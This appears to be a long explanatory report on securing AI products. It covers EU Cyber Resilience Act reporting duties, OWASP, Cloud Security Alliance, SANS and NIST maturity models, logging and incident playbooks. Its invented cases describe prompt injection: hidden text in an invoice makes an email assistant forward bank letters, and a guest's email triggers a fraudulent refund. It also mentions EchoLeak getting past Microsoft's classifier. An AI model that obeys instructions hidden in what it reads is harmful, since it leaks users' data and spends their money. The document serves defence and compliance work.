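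There is little other evidence of how the duty is working. ENISA's page does not include the number of reports, and the agency's first trend report is due by September 2028. In the October update, ENISA added answers on how to cancel a report filed by mistake and why it might contact a company after a report, which suggests early users had asked about both.

Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Lawyers and commentators disagree about when enforcement starts. ComplexDiscovery points out that the article on penalties is not among those that took effect early, so fines appear to start only in December 2027. Mondaq's *It's LIVE* (2026) says authorities can enforce the reporting duty now. Both may be right, if authorities can already demand a report but can't yet fine a company for failing to send one.

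### An invented attack on an AI assistant

Suppose a company in Ghent sells an AI assistant that customers install on their computers. It reads the user's email, drafts replies and can send them. The company runs an open-weight model (one that anybody can download) on its own servers, so the Act covers the servers as well as the installed program. An attacker sends customers an invoice containing hidden instructions for the assistant to forward recent emails from their bank.

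| Time in March 2027 | What happens | Effect under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1, 09:00 | A customer complains that the assistant sent bank letters to a stranger | The company begins its assessment |
| Tuesday 2, 14:00 | An engineer finds the hidden text and the forwarded letters in three customers' logs | The company is aware, and the clock starts |
| Wednesday 3, 14:00 | The company is still investigating | Deadline for the early warning |
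| Thursday 4, 18:00 | The company limits the assistant to sending email only to people the user has written to before | A mitigating measure is available |
| Friday 5, 14:00 | The company knows which customers lost data | Deadline for the fuller notification |
| Thursday 18 | The new limit is working | Deadline for the final report |

The reporting deadline runs from when the maker becomes aware of the attack, not from the customer's complaint. Under the Commission's guidance, a maker becomes aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty that attackers are exploiting its product. The assistant might have misunderstood the user, and the maker needs logs to rule this out. A company that kept no record of what its assistant read and sent might never reach that certainty, so it might never have to report. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act*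 (2025) confirm that the reporting duty doesn't oblige makers to monitor for attacks. This gap should narrow from December 2027, when the Act's product requirements will include recording and monitoring relevant internal activity.

It is less clear what the company should report as the vulnerability. The Act defines one as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, which is broad enough to include the model's tendency to follow instructions in an email. But under the Commission's FAQ, every maker whose product contains an exploited vulnerability from a shared component must report it, unless attackers can't exploit it in that product. If the model's tendency were the vulnerability, one attack in Ghent could oblige every company selling a similar assistant built on the same model to file a report, and none of them could report a complete fix.

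It is more workable to treat the assistant's ability to send private mail to any address without asking as the vulnerability. Only the Ghent company has to report that ability, and the company can change it. This is close to Microsoft's practice of numbering each exit in ReLeak and has the same drawback, since the authorities would receive separate reports about one underlying weakness. The company can reduce the problem by naming prompt injection as the cause in each report.

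The limit on recipients should count as a measure the company can report. The final deadline runs from a "corrective or mitigating measure", and the European Commission accepts remedies other than patches, including workarounds and instructions for switching off a feature. The limit is imperfect because an attacker who has taken over a known contact's mailbox could still receive the letters. Retraining the model alone would be a weaker measure to report, since the Act doesn't specify how far an attack's success rate has to fall.

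If the company found no measure, the 14 days would never start. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* lists an intermediate report that the national team can request, which may be the only further pressure on the company. If the company instead reported the theft as a severe incident and filed the 72-hour notification on 5 March, it would owe the final report by 5 April, with or without a fix.

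### Selling a product with a known weakness

From 11 December 2027, products placed on the EU market must be "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Read literally, this could stop anyone from selling an assistant that reads email from strangers and can act on it, because prompt injection is a known vulnerability that attackers can exploit.

The Commission's FAQ supports a more permissive reading. An exploitable vulnerability is one that an adversary could use effectively "under practical operational conditions". The maker judges this through its own risk assessment, which considers, among other factors, whether compensating controls already prevent exploitation. In the FAQ's example, an attacker can skip a phone's password check only by taking the phone apart and using a laser on it, so the maker may conclude that the vulnerability isn't exploitable. By the same reasoning, an injected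 instruction to steal data isn't exploitable in an assistant that can't send anything out.

On the stricter reading of the same definition, a filter that stops most injections still leaves some that an adversary can use under ordinary conditions, and the adversary can easily send more emails. If the Ghent company let its assistant send mail freely and relied on a classifier that blocks 99% of injections that would otherwise work, an attacker who wrote to 10,000 customers would succeed about 100 times. The FAQ's phone example offers little support for calling such a flaw unexploitable.

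A maker could also argue that the ban on "known" vulnerabilities covers specific attack routes and not the general weakness. It is widely known that language models are open to injection, but a company may not know of a working attack on its own assistant. This reading would let most assistants stay on sale, but it would reward companies that don't look for attacks. The Act limits this by requiring makers to test their products regularly, since any working attack they find is then known to them.

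The safest controls are therefore those that hold whatever the model does, such as blocking outside connections or refusing unknown recipients. Filters and retraining help, but on their own they are weak grounds for claiming compliance. User approval falls in between, because it stops an attack only if people read what they approve. Even a firm control needs testing. Microsoft's documentation described Copilot's sandbox as closed to outgoing traffic until Cato's researchers found a way out. The FAQ isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

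The requirement applies when a company places a product on the market, which for downloadable software is a single moment. The European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a March draft that the July version replaced, explains that later versions keep the original date unless they include a "substantial modification". A model retrained to resist injections would probably keep the original date. An update that let a read-only assistant send email would probably be a substantial modification, because it changes the product's risk, and the company would have to meet the requirement again. The same rule limits the exemption for products already on sale in December 2027, since AI products often gain new abilities.

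After the sale, makers have to deal with vulnerabilities according to risk, normally for at least five years, but they don't have to patch every one. If a supplier won't fix a component, the maker can disable the affected function, replace the component or write its own fix. The Ghent company could use the first two options for its model, but it can't write a patch that ends prompt injection. The FAQ mentions withdrawal or recall for exceptional cases where a very serious vulnerability has no adequate remedy. For an assistant, switching off the dangerous function would usually come first.

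### The AI Act's separate duties

The EU's AI Act, also from 2024, classifies systems mainly by what people use them for. A system that scores job applicants is high-risk even if it is a web service that the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover. An ordinary email assistant usually isn't high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must protect them against attempts to change their behaviour, including poisoned training data and manipulated inputs. The AI Act requires security appropriate to the circumstances and doesn't ban known exploitable vulnerabilities. For systems under both laws, meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, so the dispute about compensating controls matters for both.

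The incident duties differ more. Under the AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system must report when the system has led to serious harm, such as a death, major damage to property, disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, whether or not an attacker was involved. The provider normally has up to 15 days to report, but only 10 after a death and two after disruption of critical infrastructure. If a hidden line in a CV made an installed hiring program approve one unqualified candidate, the maker might have to report it within 24 hours under the Cyber Resilience Act but not at all under the AI Act. If the same program rejected applicants because of their ethnicity and no attacker was involved, the maker could have to report it under the AI Act but not under the Cyber Resilience Act.

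The 2026 amendments postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate. The incident-reporting duty for high-risk systems depends on the same classification, so in practice it is postponed too. Under separate rules, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to secure those models and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office since August 2025.

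The Commission has not yet settled how companies should combine the two laws. Its March draft left the overlap to possible later guidance, and minutes of a Commission expert group list the subject among the points discussed after the public consultation. If one attack triggered both duties, a maker would have to report it on ENISA's platform within 24 hours and separately to a national market surveillance authority on the AI Act's timetable.

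## OWASP's AI Maturity Assessment: extending a software security model to AI

The AI Maturity Assessment (AIMA) is a maturity model that companies building AI products can use to rate their security. OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit community that publishes free security guidance, released it in August 2025. AIMA adapts OWASP's older Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM), which covers ordinary software.

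### How SAMM grades a company

Maturity models in software engineering go back to the Capability Maturity Model, which Watts Humphrey set out in 1989. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) repeats a 1990s criticism that real organisations rarely fit a single maturity level, because their teams work at different levels and don't improve in the model's order.

SAMM partly avoids this problem by grading each practice separately. OWASP's *Quick start guide for version 2.0* divides the model into 15 security practices under five business functions: governance, design, implementation, verification and operations. Each practice has two streams of activities, and each stream has three levels above a starting point of 0, where a company does nothing. At level 1 the company carries out the practice ad hoc, at level 2 it does so efficiently and effectively, and at level 3 it has mastered the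 practice at scale.

One stream covers software dependencies, the outside components that a program relies on. At level 1, according to OWASP's *From Maturity to Mastery* (2026), a company should "create records with Bill of Materials of your applications and opportunistically analyze these". At level 2 it evaluates its dependencies and reacts promptly to risks in them, and at level 3 it analyses them as closely as its own code. On the day of the LiteLLM attack, a company at level 1 might have had the library on a list, but only at level 2 or above would someone have been responsible for responding quickly. OWASP lets each company set its own target for each practice.

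OWASP's *Step 2*, a guide to carrying out the assessment, explains that assessors answer multiple-choice questions about the activities in a practice, average the answers at each maturity level and add the averages. Suppose an answer is worth 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on how many of the company's applications the activity covers. A company that does both level 1 activities for all its applications averages 1 at that level. If it does one level 2 activity for all its applications and the other for half of them, it averages 0.75 at level 2. If it does nothing at level 3, it scores 1.75 for the practice.

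An average score can hide a serious gap. OWASP's *Benchmark Report* gives the example of three practices that score 0, 3 and 3. Their average is 2, which looks mature, although the company does nothing in one of them.

### What AIMA keeps and what it adds

AIMA has eight domains. SecurityCareers.help's *Building Trustworthy AI* outlines them as follows, and the last column compares them with SAMM:

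| AIMA domain | What it covers | Relation to SAMM |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI | Ethics, effects on society, transparency, fairness and bias | New |
| Governance | Strategy, metrics, policy, compliance and training | Carried over |
| Data management | Data quality and integrity, accountability, training data | New |
| Privacy | Collecting little data, using it only for its stated purpose, user control | New |
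| Design | Threat assessment, security architecture and requirements | Carried over |
| Implementation | Secure building and deployment, handling of defects | Carried over |
| Verification | Security testing, testing against requirements, architecture assessment | Carried over |
| Operations | Incident, event and operational management | Carried over, with one change |

AIMA has event management where SAMM has environment management, the operations practice that covers secure configuration and updates. A company that replaced SAMM with AIMA should check that somebody still assesses how fast it installs updates, because attackers can exploit delays, as they did with Langflow.

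Data management is the new domain most directly relevant to security. Programmers write the logic of ordinary software, so SAMM had little reason to examine training data, which the RAND researchers ranked as the greatest overall risk in generative AI. The privacy domain also improves security. If a company gives its assistant only the customer records it needs for a task, an attacker who injects an instruction can steal less.

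The responsible AI domain includes flaws that need no attacker, such as a hiring program that rejects applicants because of their ethnicity. Few vendors in the Edinburgh study accepted reports of such flaws, so companies benefit from assessing how they handle them. But covering so much makes the assessment demanding. Tripwire, a security company, notes that no single team can own it and that many organisations underestimate the time and expertise it takes. Tools for testing bias, explaining a model's decisions and defending it against attacks are also limited or fragmented, so an assessor may have to rely mostly on documents.

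Each domain has two streams. "Create & Promote" covers setting up a practice, and "Measure & Improve" covers finding out whether it works and refining it. In a lightweight assessment, a company's staff fill in yes-or-no worksheets from interviews and documents. In a detailed assessment, the assessor also collects evidence, such as training records and model evaluation reports, and checks that people do what the documents describe.

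AIMA's scoring differs from SAMM's current method. In AIMA, a company reaches a level in a practice only if it can answer yes to every question up to that level. If it also meets some of the criteria for the next level, it gets a plus sign, as in "1+".

### An invented firm scores its assistant

Suppose a firm sells an AI assistant to hotels. The assistant uses another company's hosted model to read guests' emails, change bookings and issue refunds. An assessor using SAMM has given the firm's software 2.25 for incident management, 2.00 for environment management and 1.75 for operational management. Its average for operations is 2.00, a little above the 1.81 in OWASP's benchmark.

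The firm now assesses incident management for the assistant alone, under AIMA's rule. The questions in this table are invented, like the firm, and only the scoring rule and the names of the streams come from AIMA:

| Level | Stream | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Create & Promote | Has the firm named the people who respond when the assistant misbehaves? | Yes |
| 1 | Measure & Improve | Does it log what the assistant reads and which tools it uses? | No |
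| 2 | Create & Promote | Can staff follow a written procedure to switch off a single tool, such as refunds? | Yes |
| 2 | Measure & Improve | Does the firm measure how long it takes to notice misuse? | No |
| 3 | Create & Promote | Does it rehearse its response to a prompt injection every year? | No |
| 3 | Measure & Improve | Does it rerun the attacks from past incidents after each change of model? | No |

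One "no" at level 1 keeps the firm below that level, so it scores 0+. Its SAMM score of 2.25 was still accurate, because the firm logs requests to its web servers and database and has trained staff who examine them. But when an injected instruction makes the assistant issue a refund, the assistant uses its own valid account, so the refund looks ordinary in the logs.

Part of the drop from 2.25 to 0+ comes from the scoring rule. Under SAMM's method, which scores 1 for yes and 0 for no, the same six answers would give the firm 0.5 for level 1, 0.5 for level 2 and 0 for level 3, a total of 1.0. AIMA's rule is harsher because a more advanced activity can't make up for a missing basic one. That suits this case because a procedure for switching off refunds is of little use if nobody can see that the refunds are fraudulent.

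The firm bases its plan for the next year on this gap. From January to March, engineers add logs of the text the assistant reads and the tools it uses, which raises the score to 1+. From April, a tester sends the assistant a harmless injection each month, and the firm records how long its staff take to notice, which raises the score to 2. By December the firm has a set of past attacks that it reruns whenever the model changes, and it scores 2+. It postpones a yearly rehearsal because the monthly tests already give staff some practice.

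The logs have to come first, because without them staff would have nothing to notice and engineers would have no record of past attacks to rerun. AIMA's levels happen to give the right order here, but in other cases a firm may need to work out which activities depend on others, because the levels don't include that information.

### Three questions about weaknesses that have no patch

At 2+, the hotel firm would notice a fraudulent refund sooner, but a guest's email could still cause one. To deal with prompt injection, an assessment also has to establish who accepts the remaining risk, whether the firm retests its fixes after each model update, and whether it keeps untrusted text away from powerful tools. Each of these questions fits into one of AIMA's domains, but the outlines by SecurityCareers.help and Tripwire mention none of them by name. OWASP lets companies adapt the model, so a firm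 can add the questions to its worksheets.

Risk acceptance belongs under governance. SAMM already allows a company to accept a risk instead of removing it, but OWASP found that companies rarely use this option. Blocking the release of software that contains a known vulnerability is a level 3 activity in SAMM's secure build practice, and many companies are also reluctant to do this. For the hotel assistant, a rule that blocks any release with a working injection would block every release, because a persistent tester will eventually find one. The team would probably drop the test and no longer have a record of the risk.

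A written acceptance avoids this. For example, the firm's operations director could accept the risk for six months, provided that fewer than 1% of test injections succeed and a person approves any refund above €100. If a new version of the model fails the condition, the director has to decide again. OWASP's *General controls*, from its AI Exchange guidance, suggests that before a company uses AI at all, it should ask whether mitigations can sufficiently contain unwanted behaviour. If they can't, accepting the risk on paper doesn't help the hotel's guests.

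Retesting belongs under verification, which has the lowest average score of the five functions in OWASP's benchmark, at 1.12 out of 3. Companies rarely turn the results of penetration tests (attacks they commission on their own systems) into tests they can repeat. Repeatable tests matter even more for AI products, because changing the model can make a product vulnerable again to an attack that the old model had been trained to resist. OpenAI and Anthropic retest as part of retraining, but a firm that builds on a hosted model has to run its own tests, and it may not know when the provider has changed the model.

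The firm should rerun each old attack at least thirty times, both on a schedule and after every announced change, because a single attempt can miss an attack that still works. If an injection works 20% of the time, one attempt will miss it four times out of five, but thirty attempts will all miss it only about once in a thousand.

Separating untrusted text from powerful tools is a design task. The hotel firm could limit refunds to the card that paid for the booking and to the amount paid. An ordinary program would check both conditions, whatever the model had read in an email. A fraudster could still get an undeserved refund on a real booking, but couldn't send other guests' money to a new account. Threat modelling, which means working out in advance how someone could attack a system, is the usual way to identify such controls. OWASP's benchmark describes it as fairly simple and cheap, but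 underused because many companies think it is complicated and managers don't support it.

### Extending the old model or writing a new one

The team that maintains SAMM argued in January 2026, five months after AIMA came out, that SAMM still applies to AI because it isn't tied to any technology, even though it doesn't mention AI. OWASP's *Navigating the AI Frontier* (2026) summarises a podcast in which Sebastien Deleersnyder and Nariman Aga-Tagiyev of the core team make this argument. An AI company needs threat modelling, security requirements, testing and incident response like any other software company. SAMM's governance practices also cover new risks such as data poisoning, though only at a high level.

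The team says that, for detail, companies "will need to go to very specific frameworks to find right controls". It plans to revise SAMM's wording, add guidance on prompt injection and link to other OWASP resources, but not to change the model's structure. Its examples of those resources are the AI Exchange and a list of the top ten risks in generative AI, and do not include AIMA.

OWASP has changed that structure before. *SAMM Core V1.5* (2017) has 12 practices, and version 2.0 added a function for building and deploying software. A similar addition for data would give SAMM most of what AIMA contributes to security. The team's caution is also reasonable, because companies that have tracked their SAMM scores for years would be unable to compare old and new scores each time the structure changed.

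SecurityCareers.help makes the case for separate criteria by arguing that older maturity models weren't designed for AI systems' unpredictable behaviour, opaque reasoning and dependence on data. At the hotel firm, for example, the assessor asked whether the firm could detect incidents. The correct answer was yes for the web servers and would have been no for the assistant, but SAMM did not prompt the assessor to ask about the assistant separately.

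Better guidance could also solve this without a new maturity model. SAMM allows a company to assess a single team or product, so the hotel firm could have scored the assistant separately and used OWASP's AI guidance to interpret each question. The disagreement is then mostly about whether assessors will do that unprompted. Companies rarely use SAMM's existing option to accept a risk, so they would probably overlook optional guidance too, and explicit AI questions are safer. A company can avoid two full assessments by keeping SAMM for all its software, adding AIMA's data management and privacy domains, and writing a few extra questions for each product in which a model reads outsiders' text.

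OWASP's third approach is its AI Security Verification Standard, which lists technical requirements that a tester can check and assigns each to one of three levels of assurance. It extends an earlier OWASP standard for web applications. A company can use a maturity model to assess whether it tests regularly, and use this standard to decide what to look for in those tests.

AIMA may change considerably, since OWASP's *Other Projects* lists it as an incubator project, the category for work that is still developing. It also has more competition. Cycode's *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared* (2026) counts five independent AI maturity models released between August 2025 and June 2026. One is a second OWASP model, for companies that adopt AI, which uses a grid of nine types of AI use and five levels of governance. A few of the 45 combinations carry a warning not to deploy if governance is below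 level 3. Unlike AIMA's domain scores, this links the required level to what the AI can do. Another of the five, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)*, is for security programmes that defend the AI a business already uses.

### Do higher scores mean fewer incidents?

OWASP's benchmark doesn't show whether companies with higher scores have fewer incidents, because it includes companies' scores but not their incidents. It covers only 30 assessments, mostly of large multinationals. The average score is 1.44 out of 3, and OWASP thinks a random sample of 30 companies would score lower.

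A fair test would also be hard to design. Large companies score higher, but they may attract more attackers. A company that improves its incident management will notice attacks it used to miss, so its recorded incidents may rise as its security gets better. Researchers would have to follow similar companies over several years and compare the damage from incidents as well as their number. OWASP adds that the metrics companies use, such as counts of vulnerabilities from scanning tools, are often poor measures of risk because the tools raise false alarms and ignore how a system works.

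Companies can manipulate their scores. OWASP warns that a team can raise a low score quickly by writing a policy or designing a training course, with little real improvement. It also suggests that companies use their scorecards to negotiate cheaper cyber insurance or to assess firms they might buy, and both uses give someone a reason to score generously.

In OWASP's data, outside assessors surprisingly gave higher scores than companies gave themselves, although outside assessment is the usual remedy for generous self-scoring. OWASP suggests this may be because teams prepare for an outside assessment as if it were an audit, or because they have already fixed the gaps found in an earlier self-assessment. The comparison is weak because outside experts did more than 80% of the 30 assessments, leaving at most five others.

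Cycode, which sells tools for monitoring AI use in software development, argues that self-assessment works especially badly for AI. It cites a survey in which 90% of organisations claim to know what AI they use, while 59% have confirmed or suspect that staff use AI tools without approval. If the same organisations answered both questions, at least 49% gave both answers. These answers don't always conflict, because a company may have confirmed the unapproved tools by looking for them. A company that only suspects unapproved use has less basis for claiming to know what AI it uses.

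Cycode recommends giving credit for a level only if a named person can produce proof within one business day. For the hotel firm, proof of logging could be last Tuesday's record of what the assistant read and which refunds it issued. AIMA's detailed assessment already includes checking for this kind of evidence, and a one-day limit would make it harder to prepare it just for the assessor.

The SAMM team describes another way a score can mislead, which it calls "maturity inflation". If programmers start using AI to write ten times as much code, the previous year's score may no longer describe how well the company checks its software. Suppose two reviewers examined all of the company's 100 changes a week, and the company now makes 1,000. If they still examine 100, they cover 10% of the changes, but the last assessment records full coverage. The company should repeat the assessment when its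 output changes rather than wait for the annual review.

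## The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Security Maturity Model: a programme for organisations that use AI

OWASP wrote its AI Maturity Assessment for companies that build AI products, but most organisations mainly buy them. Suppose a housing association with 400 staff uses three AI systems. Employees have Microsoft 365 Copilot, a repairs assistant using a cloud-hosted model reads tenants' messages and books contractors, and a small model on the association's own server sorts scanned letters. The association trained none of these models and can repair only some of the software around them, so its security team works mostly on access, monitoring and response.

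The *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)*, which the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance released on 19 May 2026, is meant for teams in this position. It rates an organisation's security programme as a whole, while the Alliance's separate catalogue, the AI Controls Matrix, is for checking whether a particular AI project is secure. The maturity model covers only what AI changes or adds, on the assumption that the organisation already protects staff devices, accounts and networks in the usual way.

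The additions can be fairly few. In July, Cloud Security Alliance (2026) compared its catalogue with AIUC-1, another AI security standard, and found 104 controls that AIUC-1 does not cover. Of these, 97 concern areas such as physical security, staff devices and business continuity. The other seven are specific to AI, including one against prompt injection and one on testing the response to AI incidents.

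### Twelve categories and five levels

The Alliance groups its twelve categories into three domains. The last column applies them to the housing association:

| Domain | Categories | Example task for the association |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational | Governance; organisation management; identity and access; security monitoring | Decide who may approve a new AI tool |
| Structural | Infrastructure; model security; application security; data security | Limit which tenant records the repairs assistant can read |
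| Procedural | Risk and provider assessment; AI-supported development and supply chain; privacy, compliance and audit; incident response | Agree how to stop false repair bookings |

The five levels are Initial, Repeatable, Defined, Capable and Efficient. Level 1 has no objectives because an organisation at that level has no AI-specific capabilities to measure. Each of the 12 categories has one to three objectives at each level from 2 to 5, for a total of between 48 and 144.

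The objectives are indicators, so an organisation that meets one is probably at or near that level. Some describe practices that no organisation should settle for. One level 2 indicator is comparing three sources by hand, which the association could do by checking purchase records, staff sign-ins and web traffic for AI tools. This process is repeatable, but it will miss things between checks. The Alliance leaves such partial measures out of its controls catalogue but keeps them in the maturity model because they help distinguish one level from the next.

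The Alliance advises many enterprises to aim for level 3 or 4 in the foundational and structural categories, and smaller organisations for level 2 or 3. Few should try for level 5 in every category, since the cost is high and the extra reduction in risk is often small. The association might choose level 3 for identity, monitoring and incident response, but level 2 for infrastructure because it runs only one small model itself.

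Organisations may also replace an objective with one of their own if it represents the same level. This helps a small organisation, but it makes scores hard to compare and makes it easy for a team to lower the standard. The objectives are the least tested part of the model. Rich Mogull, the Cloud Security Alliance's chief analyst, wrote at the launch that the structure had drawn more than 600 public comments, while the objectives had not yet been reviewed publicly.

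### One objective in three kinds of deployment

The Alliance tags each objective with the types of deployment it applies to. The three types are hosting a model in-house, using one through a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, and using either a provider's programming interface (API) or finished software with AI built in.

Version pinning, in the model security category, shows why the type matters. Pinning means fixing the exact version of a model that a product uses. The association could write its own objective, for example that every AI product runs a model version the association has tested and changes version only after a new test. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, warns that a system that passed its tests on one version of a hosted model can become insecure when the model is updated.

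| Deployment | Can the association hold the version still? | What it can change after a successful injection | What it must leave to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own server (letter sorter) | Yes, because it has the model file | Server, surrounding software, permissions and the model itself | Developing a better base model |
| Cloud platform (repairs assistant) | Yes, until the provider retires the version | Permissions, instructions, filters and choice of version | The model's training and the platform's servers |
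| Direct API | Yes, if the provider offers fixed versions | The same as on a cloud platform | The model's training and the provider's servers |
| Finished software (Copilot) | Usually not | Which staff and files it covers, and whether to use it | Almost everything else |

Pinning a model on a cloud platform may take more than choosing a version. Turbot, which sells cloud-management software, tells Microsoft Azure customers in its documentation page *Azure > AI Foundry > Deployment > Model Version* to turn off automatic upgrades as well. Otherwise, Azure and Turbot's software will keep reversing each other's changes. For a direct API, FINOS requires every request from a live application to name an explicit version.

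A single tag is too coarse to cover both direct APIs and finished software, because a developer who calls an API can specify a model version but an office manager who buys Copilot can't. The association would have to rely on its contract. FINOS's *Version (pinning) of the foundational model* advises buyers to require suppliers to number their versions, publish release notes and tell users when a new version arrives or an old one is about to be withdrawn. Microsoft is unlikely to negotiate these terms with a customer that has 400 users, so the association should find out before it buys what notice it will get.

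The Alliance also divides responsibility for individual controls. Its catalogue requires an independent assessment at least once a year. The Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* covers a customer's own use and configuration of AI, while *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* covers training environments and data pipelines. The association can therefore audit its Copilot settings, but for the model it has to request the provider's audit reports.

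Anthropic's published tests suggest that newer models often resist prompt injection better, so an organisation that pins an old version for years misses that improvement. It makes more sense to pin a version only for as long as it takes to test the next one.

### SANS, OWASP and NIST

The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, released its own model a week before the Alliance did. The *SANS AI Security Maturity Model™ eBook* (Cochran, 2026) scores organisations from 0 to 5 on each of three "pillars": protecting AI, using AI for security work, and governing AI. A capability that the organisation can't document earns at most 2 points. The launch announcement (SANS Institute, 2026) rates a 30-person company with evidence for stage 2 as more secure than a large enterprise that claims stage 3 without proof.

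By default, protection and governance each count for 35% of the score, and the use of AI for security counts for 30%. The overall stage can't be more than one above either the governance score or the lowest pillar score. The governance limit has no effect, because the lowest pillar can't score higher than governance.

If the housing association scores 3 for protection, 3 for governance and 1 for its own use of AI in security, its weighted score is 0.35 × 3 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.30 × 1 = 2.4. The overall score can be at most one stage above the lowest pillar, so it is reduced to 2. The Alliance would not count the weak pillar, because its model deliberately leaves out how well a security team uses AI. SANS argues that a severe imbalance is a weakness however strong the other pillars are. That is convincing for governance, because nobody can enforce limits on an assistant without the authority to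 set them, but less convincing for the use of AI in security work. A team that sorts its alerts by hand may react more slowly, but that does not make the repairs assistant easier to trick.

OWASP's adoption model, published on 3 June, rates individual agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), a team places an agent on a scale of six types, from unapproved tools to custom agents the organisation built, and compares the type with the level of governance, from 0 to 3. Where governance is too weak for the agent, the team invests in controls designed for agents or reduces the agent's permissions until the existing controls are enough. Cycode described a larger grid, so the two accounts may cover different versions.

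A small organisation benefits most from that choice. The housing association may need a year to improve its governance, but this week it can change the repairs assistant to draft bookings for staff to confirm. A programme-wide score like the Alliance's could be respectable even if this one agent had far too much freedom.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has two related projects, and as of August 2026 it had finished neither. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft that was open for comment until 30 January 2026. It applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI and, like SANS, covers both using AI for defence and protecting AI. NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026, but in June its page for the project, now called the *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed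 the status as "Reviewing Comments".

The other project will produce control overlays, which are sets of controls selected from NIST's security catalogue and adapted to a particular kind of system. In January, NIST (2026) released an outline of an overlay for predictive AI, such as a program that scores loan applications. In May, the publication list for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) contained a taxonomy of attacks but no overlay. By August, NIST had renamed the project "Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems" and still described the overlays as future work. Buyers could take the new name to mean that the project no longer concerns ordinary products, but the page with the new name links to the outline for predictive AI.

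| Source | What it rates | What a team does about a poor result |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | The security programme, in 12 categories | Sets a target level and date for each category |
| SANS | The organisation, in three weighted pillars | Finds evidence and raises the weakest pillar |
| OWASP's adoption model | Each agent against its governance | Adds controls or cuts the agent's permissions |
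| NIST's profile and overlays | Nothing yet, since both are unfinished | Links AI work to a framework it may already use |

### Inventory, identities and logs

An organisation has to find its AI products before it can protect them. The SANS Institute's *Self-Assessment Tool* (2026) scores an organisation 2 if its inventory covers only approved tools, and 3 if the inventory is complete and lists each tool's owner, approved use and type of data. The association's entry for the repairs assistant should also record which tools the assistant can use, how to switch it off and when somebody last tested it. An AI bill of materials doesn't normally cover these details.

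Unapproved tools are the hardest part. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) compares five established frameworks, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and the ISO standards for information security and AI management. It concludes that none deals with staff's unapproved use of AI in enough operational detail for public bodies. It also describes a gap in responsibility, because IT, security, legal and procurement departments each have a defined remit and none covers a caseworker pasting a letter into a chatbot. The researchers have yet to test this conceptual analysis through interviews or case studies, but the gap is easy to recognise, and an organisation can close it by making one department responsible.

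Each agent also needs its own identity, meaning an account that nobody else uses. If the repairs assistant worked through a housing officer's account, the records would attribute its bookings to the officer, and it could open everything the officer can. If the assistant has its own account, the team can limit it to reading repair requests and booking approved contractors for up to €300. If somebody steals its credentials, the team can cancel them without locking out a colleague. SANS requires every agent to have a documented human owner from stage 3.

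Cochran adds a "Principle of Least Agency", under which a team should confirm that a task needs an agent before deciding what the agent may access. A tenant booking an annual boiler check could use an ordinary web form, which can't follow instructions hidden in a message. The association would then need the assistant only for requests that tenants describe in their own words.

Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group that works under the standards body OASIS Open, lists what an AI system should log. The table applies its main fields to an invented booking:

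| Field | Entry | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Repairs assistant's own account | No member of staff made the booking |
| Text received | The tenant's whole message | Whether it contained hidden instructions |
| Documents retrieved | Contractor price list | What else the model read |
| Model version | The version approved in March | Whether the behaviour began with an update |
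| Tool call | Booked a plumber for €280 | What somebody has to reverse |
| Trace number | The same number in every entry for this request | Which entries belong together |

The log must also keep the model's exact output, because an investigator who enters the same message again may get a different answer. The Coalition's list has no field for human approval, although SANS treats this as the main test of an incident record. An organisation at stage 3 or above should be able to show the chain from a person's authorisation to the agent's action. The association should therefore record who approved each booking above the limit.

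Complete logs create a privacy risk. If a tenant writing about damp mentions a child's asthma, the log will hold medical details that the repairs team doesn't need. The Coalition recommends privacy controls on prompt logs and deciding at the design stage how long to keep them. For Copilot, the association can examine only what Microsoft records and shares, so this objective also depends on the type of deployment.

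### An incident playbook and a way to switch things off

A playbook is a prepared list of steps for one kind of incident. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks* (2025) announced the Coalition's framework in November 2025, and it includes six sample playbooks. The one for prompt injection begins with a scan of users' messages, retrieved documents and agents' settings for known attack patterns. If the scan finds an injection, the next step depends on where it was:

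- In a user's message, staff suspend the session and a person reviews the conversation.
- In a retrieved document, staff filter or remove the document.
- In an agent's settings, staff take the agent offline and start a security review.

The team then alerts the security operations centre and records the incident.

Under this playbook, the response ends if the scan finds nothing. The EchoLeak email would probably have passed such a scan, since its writers addressed it to a human reader and got it past Microsoft's classifier. An organisation that adopts the playbook should add other triggers, such as a complaint from a tenant or a booking at an address the association doesn't own. The Coalition's wider guidance lists user complaints and unusual tool use among the signs to watch for.

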